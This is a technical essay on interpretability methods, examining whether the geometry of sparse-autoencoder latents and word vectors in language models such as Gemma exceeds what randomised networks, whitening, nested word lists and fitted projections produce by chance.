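|---|---|
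| Step-0 | The architecture and the original weights before any training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, plus the trained vectors for reading and predicting tokens |
| Noise control | All the trained weights, but with fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs |

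They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied and scored descriptions of 100 latents from each. The score measured how well a language model could use a description to recognise the tokens that activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The scores therefore often failed to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, although they did distinguish text from noise. The reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern.

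The overlap depended on model size. The randomised versions of the smallest model had relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models.

What did distinguish the trained models was a simple measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

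$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "cheese" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't show the same rise, so their latents mostly stood for one or a few tokens. The noise control also had high entropy, however, so a latent that fires on many tokens may represent something general or nothing in particular.

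Latents for single tokens can be readable even when the network is untrained, because it still gives the word "cheese" a similar activation each time it occurs, and a latent that detects this is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also show that a random layer can preserve sparse structure in its input. If the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ is sparse, multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The sparse coefficients $z$ are unchanged, and the new directions are the columns of $WD$. In toy experiments, small random networks with a nonlinearity sometimes made their inputs look even sparser.

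A random layer can also preserve geometry. If the entries of $W$ are independent Gaussian numbers, multiplying two vectors by $W$ changes their cosine by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions. Clusters in the word embeddings would therefore survive several random linear layers nearly intact. Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, could add more structure. Even with random weights, it mixes vectors from earlier tokens into each activation, so words that appear in similar contexts receive similar additions.

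Heap and colleagues didn't test feature geometry, but their variants would separate these explanations. We could calculate the same statistic for every variant, such as the similarity of latents that fire together. The step-0 model would show how much the text, the architecture and the autoencoder produce together. Keeping the trained embeddings and re-randomising everything else would add the embeddings' effect. Only the excess in the fully trained model would then need to be explained by what its later layers had learned.

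### One feature, many similar latents

Autoencoders can also create closeness where the network has none. One way is feature splitting, in which broad latents divide as autoencoders get wider. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a related effect from earlier work, called absorption. If an autoencoder has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", the general latent may fail to fire on "lion".

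Absorption has a geometric consequence. Suppose the network represents "starts with L", "lion" and "lemon" by three directions $g$, $a$ and $b$, all at right angles and equally strong. The activation for "lion" is then $a + g$. Firing two latents would reconstruct it, but a single latent pointing along $a + g$ does so more cheaply, and the same is true of "lemon" and $b + g$. The cosine between these two latents is

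$$\frac{(a+g)\cdot(b+g)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Each also has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent. A map of the decoder would show the L-words tightly clustered around the general latent, even though the network's own features were all at right angles. The words do share a property, but the closeness comes from the sparsity penalty.

The autoencoder can also cover one continuous feature with many latents. A feature whose values form a curve or surface is called a feature manifold, and the simplest example is a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, but the loss kept falling with dozens more, each covering a shorter arc.

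The L1 penalty explains why. Two neighbouring latents an angle $\theta$ apart need a total activation of $1/\cos(\theta/2)$ to reconstruct a point midway between them exactly.

| Evenly spaced latents | Angle between neighbours | Cosine between neighbours | Activation needed at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Each extra latent lowers the penalty by less than the one before. Twenty-four latents on one circle add 72 pairs with a cosine above 0.7 to the Gram matrix, where the isotropic null predicts none. Because these pairs all come from the same circle, they amount to a single observation.

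How common this is depends on how an autoencoder divides its latents among features. In Michaud and colleagues' model of this allocation, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss from a manifold with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding another latent to a common manifold eventually reduces the loss more than using it for a new rare feature. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to that manifold.

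Real autoencoders may not tile manifolds. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the trained autoencoders didn't tile the manifold, and their loss stopped improving early. Michaud and colleagues think real features may well vary in both ways, and they leave open whether tiling is a serious problem in practice.

Training autoencoders of several widths would help show whether a cluster of latents comes from one continuous feature or a fixed number of separate ones. If the feature is continuous, a wider autoencoder should add latents to the cluster and bring neighbours closer together, while the subspace they span stays the same. If the features are separate, the cluster should stop growing once each has a latent. For example, seven latents on a circle for the days of the week could represent seven features or one.

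### How far directions reproduce

A direction left over from a random start should change when the start changes. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same activations from a small Pythia model, in the same order, from different random starts. They matched the latents one to one to maximise total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the small model from different starts, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

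These figures are low for a definitive list of features, but they are far above chance. In the small model's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, so unrelated autoencoders would share no features by this standard.

How many latents reappear across runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random start. They compared only decoder directions and again required a cosine of 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. An older design with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents had 81% stable latents and fewer than 1% unstable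 ones, but it explained less of the variance.

The stable latents limit how far lazy training can apply. If a latent has a cosine of $c$ with some target direction in each of two runs, and what remains of its two random starts is unrelated, the cosine between the two versions is about $c^2$. For this to reach 0.7, $c$ must be at least 0.84, so each version must lie within 33 degrees of the target. Even the best placed of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions typically starts about 82 degrees away, so it must turn by at least 48 degrees, while a soft-frozen decoder allows only 37. Roughly half the latents reappeared in nearly every run, so those latents can't have stayed as close to their starts as the ones Korznikov and colleagues measured early in training. Lazy training may still affect the other half, or larger autoencoders such as the one on Llama 3 8B.

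Autoencoders that share a random initialization can look more alike than they are. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in that collection started from the same random seed. If two autoencoders of the same size each kept a cosine of 0.8 to a shared initialization, their matching directions would have a cosine of 0.64 even if what they learned was unrelated. This could inflate the similarity measured between layers.

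The directions an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. By the same strict standard that Paulo and Belrose used, a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstructions were close to the reference's much earlier, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions have settled.

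Even these percentages may overestimate how much independent runs would share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both autoencoders. Each autoencoder has at least 16,384 latents, so this would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random directions.

Some latents that don't reproduce individually may still belong to a structure that does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure similar to effective dimension, is 59–65% of the maximum, against about 80% for the stable latents. Part of this gap probably comes from sample size, because a smaller set of random directions is spread less evenly across the dimensions. There are roughly 1,600 unstable latents and 8,550 stable ones. For isotropic sets of those sizes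 in 768 dimensions, the effective dimension used earlier would be 68% and 92% of the maximum.

Their other evidence is stronger. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well in another, so these latents lie in similar regions each time. In an artificial example with 32 dimensions, 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while 20 features confined to a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but didn't settle on consistent directions within it. Continuous features would plausibly cause the same ambiguity, so it is better to run geometric tests on the subspace than on the angles inside it.

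Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing descriptions. Stability therefore depends on the language model's training, not only on the autoencoder. This test is closer to a geometric pipeline null than anything in the other two studies because it uses decoder directions instead of labels. But it measures whether each direction recurs, not how the directions are arranged.

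A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for judging whether a second run reproduces the geometry. If two latents each have a cosine of exactly 0.7 with their matches in the second run, and the errors are unrelated, a cosine of 0.3 between the original two becomes about 0.15 between their matches. A more direct test would be to match the latents from two runs and compare the cosines between the same pairs in each. Even perfect agreement wouldn't rule out the autoencoder as the source of the geometry, because absorption would pull "lion" and "lemon" together from every random start.

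## Right angles and simplices that random concepts also show

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent hierarchies of concepts with right angles, and categories with simplices (the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra). Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that completely random concepts have the same geometry. Both sides ran controls to test whether nonsense concepts would give the same result.

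The dispute is about output-word vectors. A language model has one for each token in its vocabulary and uses it to score how likely that token is to come next. These vectors don't come from a sparse autoencoder, but people who study decoder directions also whiten their vectors, average them in groups and compare a group with its subgroups. Each of these steps can make random vectors look organised.

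### A child is its parent plus something at right angles

The score of token $y$ is the dot product of its vector $\gamma(y)$ with the model's last activation. Park and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. It is an older model than Gemma 2 2B.

A vector for "animal" is a clean control if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between, say, mammals and birds. The odds between two words depend only on the difference between their scores, so every animal word, such as "dog" or "cat", must have the same dot product with the animal vector.

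The right angle then follows. Suppose the animal vector is the average of all animal words and the mammal vector is the average of all mammal words. Both averages have the same dot product with the animal vector, so

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it, so the mammal and animal vectors are not at right angles to each other. If the mammal vector is twice as long as the animal vector, for instance, their cosine is 0.5.

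The argument for simplices also starts from control, here the assumption that the model can set the probability of each category freely. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line to make fish more likely would also change the odds between mammal and bird. Under this assumption, then, three categories must form a triangle, four a tetrahedron, and so on.

As with word embeddings, these angles depend on a choice of coordinates that makes no difference to the model's predictions. Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product, which puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate it by whitening the vocabulary:

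$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

The choice matters. When they subtracted the mean but didn't whiten, the right angles disappeared.

They tested 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words have similar values, well away from zero. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B.

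*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method only covers concepts that are single tokens, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players.

### The same pictures from nonsense

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on a list of emotions and on five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each. They also ran it on the original animal words with random vectors in place of the trained ones. The plots looked much the same every time. Nonsense categories formed simplices, and joy words seemed to lie at a right angle to sadness, although one might expect the two to point in opposite directions.

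A list of unrelated words can look tidy only because we compare the words with an average that they were used to compute. Suppose we average the whitened vectors of 100 such words. A whitened vector in Gemma has a squared length of 2,048 on average, and each listed word contributes a hundredth of its vector to the average. A listed word's dot product with the average is therefore about 20.5, while for a word outside the list it is about 0. Both dot products have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the listed words are more than four standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary.

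Park and colleagues' plots of animals also show the words that defined the axes, so the plots would have shown well-separated groups for almost any lists of words.

### Why whitening pushes vectors towards right angles

Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors equally long and perpendicular to one another, whatever they were before. (Strictly, it also subtracts the mean, which leaves every pair at about 102 degrees, but the results below are the same.)

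Now we invent a hierarchy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The blegg vector is the average of its three tokens, and if each token's vector has length one,

$$\frac{a+b+c}{3}\cdot\left(a-\frac{a+b+c}{3}\right)=\frac13-\frac13=0$$

So the vector for "lant" is the vector for "blegg" plus a vector at right angles to it, as the theory predicts, even though we made up both words. (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, but it has to be the average for this equation to hold and for the vector to have the length given by Park and colleagues' definition.) The difference between blegg and rube is also at right angles to the difference between lant and nant. Any other way of sorting the six letters would work equally well.

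With so few tokens, whitening determines every angle and erases what the model had learned about how the tokens relate. It constrains the angles much less in Gemma, which has 125 tokens per dimension. Gemma's vocabulary matrix has about 524 million entries, but the covariance matrix that whitening sets has only about 2 million distinct ones. If the whitened vectors are equally long, their average squared cosine must be $1/n$, the same as for random directions. "Dog" and "cat" can still lie close together, because a few related pairs hardly affect an average over billions of pairs.

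Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can't make all of Gemma's tokens exactly perpendicular. They argue that the hierarchy's right angles would still hold to within an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This argument is correct for made-up hierarchies of random vectors, but it doesn't show that Gemma's vectors are like random ones.

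### Why random points form simplices

Four points in a room form a tetrahedron unless they happen to lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any 2,049 points form a simplex unless they all lie in one hyperplane, which is similarly unlikely. Finding that the vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a tetrahedron is therefore almost no evidence that the categories can be controlled freely, even though free control would imply a simplex.

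Golechha and colleagues make a related point about convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, so the hull of four points is a solid tetrahedron. This tetrahedron has no volume in 2,048 dimensions, so a random fifth point has no chance of landing inside it.

A random direction $x$ of length one lies outside the hull of the others even when there are 256,000 of them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the other directions, so its dot product with $x$ can't exceed the largest of theirs, which is only about 0.10. The dot product of $x$ with itself is 1. For $x$ to be inside the hull, at least one of the other vectors would have to be about ten times as long.

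Park, the paper's first author, replied that its contribution was to give concept vectors a meaningful length, and that the polytopes follow from this. If so, each category's words should gather at that category's vertex, and he said they do, with some scatter. But words used to fit a vertex will gather there even if they are unrelated, as the calculation with 100 such words showed.

The length of the vectors may be more informative than the shape they form. One reader repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but their vertices were closer to the centre than those of the animal simplices. We would expect this because unrelated vectors largely cancel when averaged, while the vectors for words in a real category share a component that remains.

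### Joy, sadness and the wrong parent

Park's reply also corrected the comparison of joy with sadness. Golechha and colleagues had plotted joy words in the plane defined by sadness and emotions in general, without estimating a vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors, or an angle of 77 degrees. This cosine is about ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so the two vectors are neither perpendicular nor opposite.

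A positive cosine between the joy and sadness vectors makes sense if they share an "emotion" component. It's also not obvious that joy and sadness should be opposites in a model that predicts words, since a sentence that begins "She was overcome with" makes both more likely.

Park also reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy. This second number is less informative, because two unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71 for the same calculation.

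The same arithmetic applies to one of the controls that Park and colleagues added to later versions of their paper. They replaced each concept's parent with a random concept and found cosines far from zero. If child and parent were unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) would be −0.71. Near-perpendicularity in high dimensions therefore can't explain the observed zeros by itself.

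This answers the simplest version of the criticism but not the blegg example, because a lant is still a blegg, whereas a random parent usually doesn't contain its child's words.

### A right angle from nested word lists

In another control, Park and colleagues kept the word lists but shuffled the vectors among the words, as in a permutation null. The "mammal" list might then hold the vectors of "sandwich", "running" and "diamond", but it was still part of the "animal" list. The cosines stayed near zero.

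Park and colleagues explain this in an appendix. Let $A$ be the average of the child's $N_a$ vectors and $B$ the average of the parent's other $N_b$ vectors. The parent's vector $P$ is the average of all of them. If the vectors are unrelated, $A$ and $B$ are nearly perpendicular, so

$$P\cdot(A-P)\approx\frac{N_b}{(N_a+N_b)^2}\left(N_a\|A\|^2-N_b\|B\|^2\right)$$

The average of $N$ unrelated whitened vectors has a squared length of about $n/N$. Both terms in the brackets then equal $n$ and cancel. A right angle appears because the child's list is part of the parent's, even if neither list means anything.

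Decoder directions would behave the same way. If we labelled 200 random directions "law" and 50 of those "contract law", the difference between the two groups' averages would be at right angles to the average of the 200. The two averages would also have a cosine of about 0.5, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the autoencoder had learned a legal hierarchy.

This control confirms the main part of the criticism. When each concept's vector is estimated from its complete word list, the right angles are not evidence that the model represents a semantic hierarchy. Park and colleagues pointed this out themselves and designed another test to avoid the problem.

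### The split-data test

In the new test, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from 70% of its words, chosen independently for each concept, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real vectors but became clearly negative with shuffled ones. The researchers note that even −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions.

We can calculate how negative the shuffled cosines should be. Each word in the child's sample now has only a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample. For unrelated vectors, this lowers the dot product of child and parent to 70% of the parent's squared length, so the difference between child and parent points partly away from the parent.

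| Child's share of the parent's words | Expected cosine, complete lists | Expected cosine, independent 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.24 |

These values come from treating each concept vector as a plain average, which Park and colleagues describe as similar to their estimator in whitened coordinates. The values are close to the reported size of the shift.

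The real vectors have a property that the shuffled ones lack, but it might only be that animal words resemble one another. Suppose the animal category has 200 words, and pairs of them have an average cosine of 0.1 after whitening. If we pick 50 of the words at random and call them "lant animals", the expected cosine in the split-data test is −0.04, give or take 0.02, compared with −0.16 for shuffled vectors. A meaningless subcategory of a real category would therefore come close to passing.

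This happens because the two samples can now give similar averages without containing the same words. The component shared by all animal words dominates the parent's vector and appears in the child's vector with about the same strength, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The test is therefore good evidence that "animal" is a real grouping in Gemma's vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that mammals have a special position within it.

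There is also an algebraic reason to expect the dot products between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent differences to average zero. If a category's subcategories cover it without overlapping, the average of their vectors, weighted by number of words, is the category's own vector. The dot products, averaged with the same weights, must then be exactly zero, even if they're large and positive for mammals and large and negative for insects. It would be more informative to measure how much the individual values vary around zero. A fair null for this would use random subsets of each parent's words, with the same sizes as the real subcategories, which the random-parent and shuffled controls don't do.

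### Evidence from words left out of the fit

Some of Park and colleagues' other evidence is stronger, though it isn't about right angles. They fitted a vector for each concept to 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members of most categories came out near 1 and random words near 0. With shuffled vectors, held-out members also came out near 0. A vector fitted to some bird words can therefore be used to tell other bird words from random words, which wouldn't work for a nonsense category.

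Sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors in the real data but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. Siblings mostly don't share words, so nesting can't explain their similarity. These results contradict any claim that whitening leaves Gemma's vectors effectively random.

A steering experiment is hard to interpret as evidence of clean control because it measures the same geometry again. Adding the plant-to-animal direction to an activation changed the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammals and reptiles by −0.06. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two word vectors, and the experiment used the same words that had defined the direction. Two unrelated lists of 200 words each would give changes of about 4.5 and 0.

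The largest of the three published examples, scientist to contestant, gave a change of 14.4. By the same estimate, unrelated lists would produce a change that large only if they were as short as 20 words. Every category had at least 50, so some real similarity among the words probably contributed. The control changed little on average, but the log odds between individual pairs of mammals and reptiles still shifted with a standard deviation of 1.2.

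So Golechha and colleagues were right that the original pictures, the simplices, and the right angles from complete word lists would look much the same for random concepts. But they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. That claim is too broad. High dimension makes unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular and simplices almost unavoidable. The right angles between parents and refinements also need nested word lists, and neither high dimension nor nesting explains the results for held-out words.

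### Right angles from co-occurrence alone

A hierarchy that passes all these controls may still exist for some reason other than clean control. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assumed that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They modeled co-occurrence as falling exponentially with distance in the hierarchy, fitted that rule to a text corpus, and constructed artificial word vectors from the rule alone.

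They then repeated the 70% test. Both Gemma's vectors and the artificial ones gave cosines near zero, while parents chosen by shuffling gave cosines far from zero. The artificial vectors weren't exactly perpendicular even without noise, so on this account the right angles are only approximate. The artificial vectors were also constructed without requiring that pushing towards "animal" leave the odds between mammals and birds unchanged.

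Nava and Wyart also tested a more specific prediction. In a small tree of organisms, the axes along which the word vectors vary most should separate plants from animals before birds from fish. They sampled many trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the leading axes of Gemma's word vectors with those predicted from co-occurrence. The match was substantially better than when they shuffled the vectors among the words, and the conclusion was similar with and without whitening.

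Whitening therefore can't be the source of this coarse-to-fine pattern. The shuffled comparison shows that position in Gemma's vocabulary space is clearly related to meaning, which is evidence against exchangeable labels. But the pattern is what we would expect if positions were random given co-occurrence.

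## Tests of decoder directions against chance at three scales

The disputed claims about right angles and simplices concern vectors for words. Li and colleagues tested decoder directions, in the broadest comparison with chance so far. At what they call the atom scale, they looked for small parallelograms of related concepts. At the brain scale, they looked for large groups of latents that fire together and have decoder directions close to each other. At the galaxy scale, they looked for departures from a round shape in the whole cloud of directions. Each test uses a different null model, so "more than chance" means something different at each scale.

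### Parallelograms of concepts

In older word-embedding models, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form an approximate parallelogram. Li and colleagues call this shape a crystal. They also count trapezoids as crystals, in which two sides are parallel but differ in length. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form a trapezoid if the two steps from country to capital point the same way.

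To find crystals, they computed the differences between all pairs of decoder directions and grouped these differences with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Two differences in the same group should be opposite sides of a parallelogram, or of a trapezoid if all the differences are first scaled to the same length. They found mostly noise.

Chance would rarely produce a good parallelogram here. Among 16,384 isotropic directions in 2,304 dimensions, there are about $10^{16}$ pairs of differences that involve four distinct directions. The best-aligned pair would have a cosine of only about 0.17, while a true parallelogram needs a cosine of 1. Two differences that involve the same direction align much more easily. If A, B and C are at right angles, then B − A and C − A have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −A. All the differences that start from A form a loose group regardless of meaning,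 and the k-means clusters could easily all be such groups.

Li and colleagues then tested activations instead of decoder directions, using pairs of words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. The parallelograms were still poor. In layer 0, the axis along which the differences varied most mainly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words in its trapezoid. They call irrelevant directions like this distractors, though they couldn't always tell what a distractor represented.

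To remove the distractors, they used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions $w$ that make this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

Here $S_B$ is the covariance of the group averages and $S_W$ is the covariance within the groups. Each group contains the differences for one relation, such as country to capital. After projection onto a few of these directions, the groups were tighter and the trapezoids looked much better.

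The improved trapezoids consist of activations, so they are not evidence of crystals among decoder directions. The abstract still lists crystals among the structures of the autoencoder's directions. In the conclusion of the journal version, Li and colleagues write more cautiously that crystals "may be revealed" when one removes the distractors.

### A fitted projection can create clusters

Subtracting a word-length direction would be fairly harmless, because the researcher can choose it without knowing each word pair's relation. But linear discriminant analysis uses the relation labels to choose its directions, and in thousands of dimensions it can separate almost any groups.

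Suppose we draw random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, randomly label half of them "country to capital" and the other half "singular to plural", and fit the discriminant direction. The table shows the typical distance between the two groups' averages along that direction, in within-group standard deviations.

| Number of random vectors | Gap between the two meaningless groups |
|---|---|
| 2,305 or fewer | Unlimited |
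| 3,000 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 |

With 2,305 vectors or fewer, there is a direction along which all members of one group project to one point and all members of the other group project to another. How closely a program approaches this separation depends on its settings. A collection of word relations can easily have fewer pairs than the model has dimensions; for example, there are only about 200 countries. The covariance of the vectors doesn't affect the table, so a covariance-matched null would give the same gaps.

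Li and colleagues report a silhouette score for the projected groups. It compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is 1 for perfectly tight groups and about 0 for groups that aren't separate. In Li and colleagues' plot of projections onto 2 to 10 dimensions, the score axis runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so the projection didn't collapse each relation to a point. The groups were easier to separate in layer 12 than in layer 0. Both layers have the same number of dimensions, so if the two fits used the same word pairs, overfitting alone should have improved the separation about equally in both. The difference between the layers suggests that some of the separation is real, but it doesn't show how much.

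They describe no test with shuffled labels or held-out word pairs, though either would take little compute. One could shuffle the word pairs among the relations, refit the projection and check whether the real silhouette score exceeds the shuffled ones. One could also fit the projection to some of the word pairs and measure how well it separates the rest, since random labels would give no separation there on average.

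A harder test would hold out whole relations. If distractors such as word length blur every relation, a projection fitted to capitals and plurals should also make the differences between present and past tenses cluster more tightly. If it has this effect only on the relations it was fitted to, it is picking out those relations rather than removing distractors.

Even in a held-out test, clustered differences may show only that countries and capitals are separate groups. If we pair every country with the wrong capital, such as Austria with Bern and Switzerland with Vienna, each difference still contains the step from the average country to the average capital, so the differences still point roughly the same way. Evidence that the model places Vienna relative to Austria requires the correct pairs to have more similar differences than the mismatched ones.

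### Groups of latents that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues grouped latents by when they fire and tested whether each group, which they call a lobe, also occupies its own region of the space. They ran about 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text, through Gemma 2 2B and used the layer 12 autoencoder, which has about 16,000 latents. A latent counted as firing if its value exceeded 1, and two latents co-occurred if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. Each document contributed at most four blocks, for a total of up to about 200,000.

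Two latents can fire in nearly all the same blocks but almost never on the same token, as the base64 latents for digits and letters do. Co-occurrence in blocks this long therefore measures whether latents fire in the same kind of document more than whether they respond to the same words.

Li and colleagues measured co-occurrence mainly with the phi coefficient, but also tried four alternatives. The simplest is the share of blocks in which two latents either both fire or both stay inactive. Two unrelated latents that each fire in 1% of blocks score 98% on this measure, but their phi coefficient is 0. The researchers found a lobe for code and mathematics with all five measures.

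The lobes come from spectral clustering, which tends to group similar items together. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers.

They then measured the relationship between lobes and positions in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and compared the two sets of groups. If $p(u,v)$ is the share of latents in lobe $u$ and geometric cluster $v$, the mutual information is

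$$I=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\ln\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

It is zero if knowing a latent's lobe tells us nothing about its geometric cluster. But two unrelated clusterings have a mutual information slightly above zero by chance, and more so when there are many clusters. At the extreme, as *FastAMI* (2023) points out, clusterings that put every item in a cluster of its own reach the highest possible value. The adjusted version subtracts the chance value and rescales the result:

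$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

$\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information over random shuffles of the labels that preserve each cluster's size. $H(U)$ and $H(V)$ are the entropies of the two clusterings, which limit how much information they can share. Adjusted mutual information averages 0 for unrelated clusterings and equals 1 for identical ones.

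In the second approach, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. They used 80% of the latents for training and the other 20% for testing. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each lobe, so guessing between two lobes gives 0.5.

The first result was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled geometric cluster labels, and the second was 74 standard deviations above the result with isotropic random directions. Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are real.

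### What 954 standard deviations measures

The adjusted mutual information behind the figure of 954 is small. Identical clusterings would score 1, but the axis of Li and colleagues' histogram ends at about 0.06. In a separate plot covering many cluster counts, the axis ends at about 0.2.

The caption doesn't give the number of lobes in the test, but two equal lobes would fit both numbers. With 16,384 latents split into two equal lobes and two equal geometric clusters, the adjusted mutual information has a standard deviation of about 0.00006 under shuffling. Multiplying that by 954 gives 0.059, just within the axis range.

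An adjusted mutual information of 0.059 means that about 64% of the latents fall in the geometric cluster that matches their lobe, compared with 50% by chance. Under shuffling, this percentage has a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, so 64% is about 36 standard deviations above chance. The mutual information for the same data is 954 standard deviations from chance. This figure is much larger because mutual information grows with roughly the square of the excess agreement, which inflates large departures when we count them in standard deviations.

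The number of standard deviations also depends on the number of latents. If 64% of the latents matched, the result would be about 60 standard deviations in an autoencoder with 1,024 latents and about 61,000 in one with 1,048,576. The relationship between firing and position would be equally strong in all three cases. The calculation also treats every latent as a separate observation, although many may be near-copies that an autoencoder produced by splitting one feature.

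The axis of the classifier's histogram runs from 0.5 to 0.8, so its balanced accuracy was probably near 0.8. If there were two lobes, a latent's direction would then predict its lobe correctly about four times in five, which is a substantial relationship.

The two effect sizes differ because the classifier is fitted to the lobe labels, while the geometric clustering doesn't use them. An accuracy near 80% and a clustering agreement of only 64% suggest that a flat boundary separates the lobes fairly well but isn't the main division in the geometry. The word "lobe" suggests anatomically distinct parts, but the measured separation is less clean than that.

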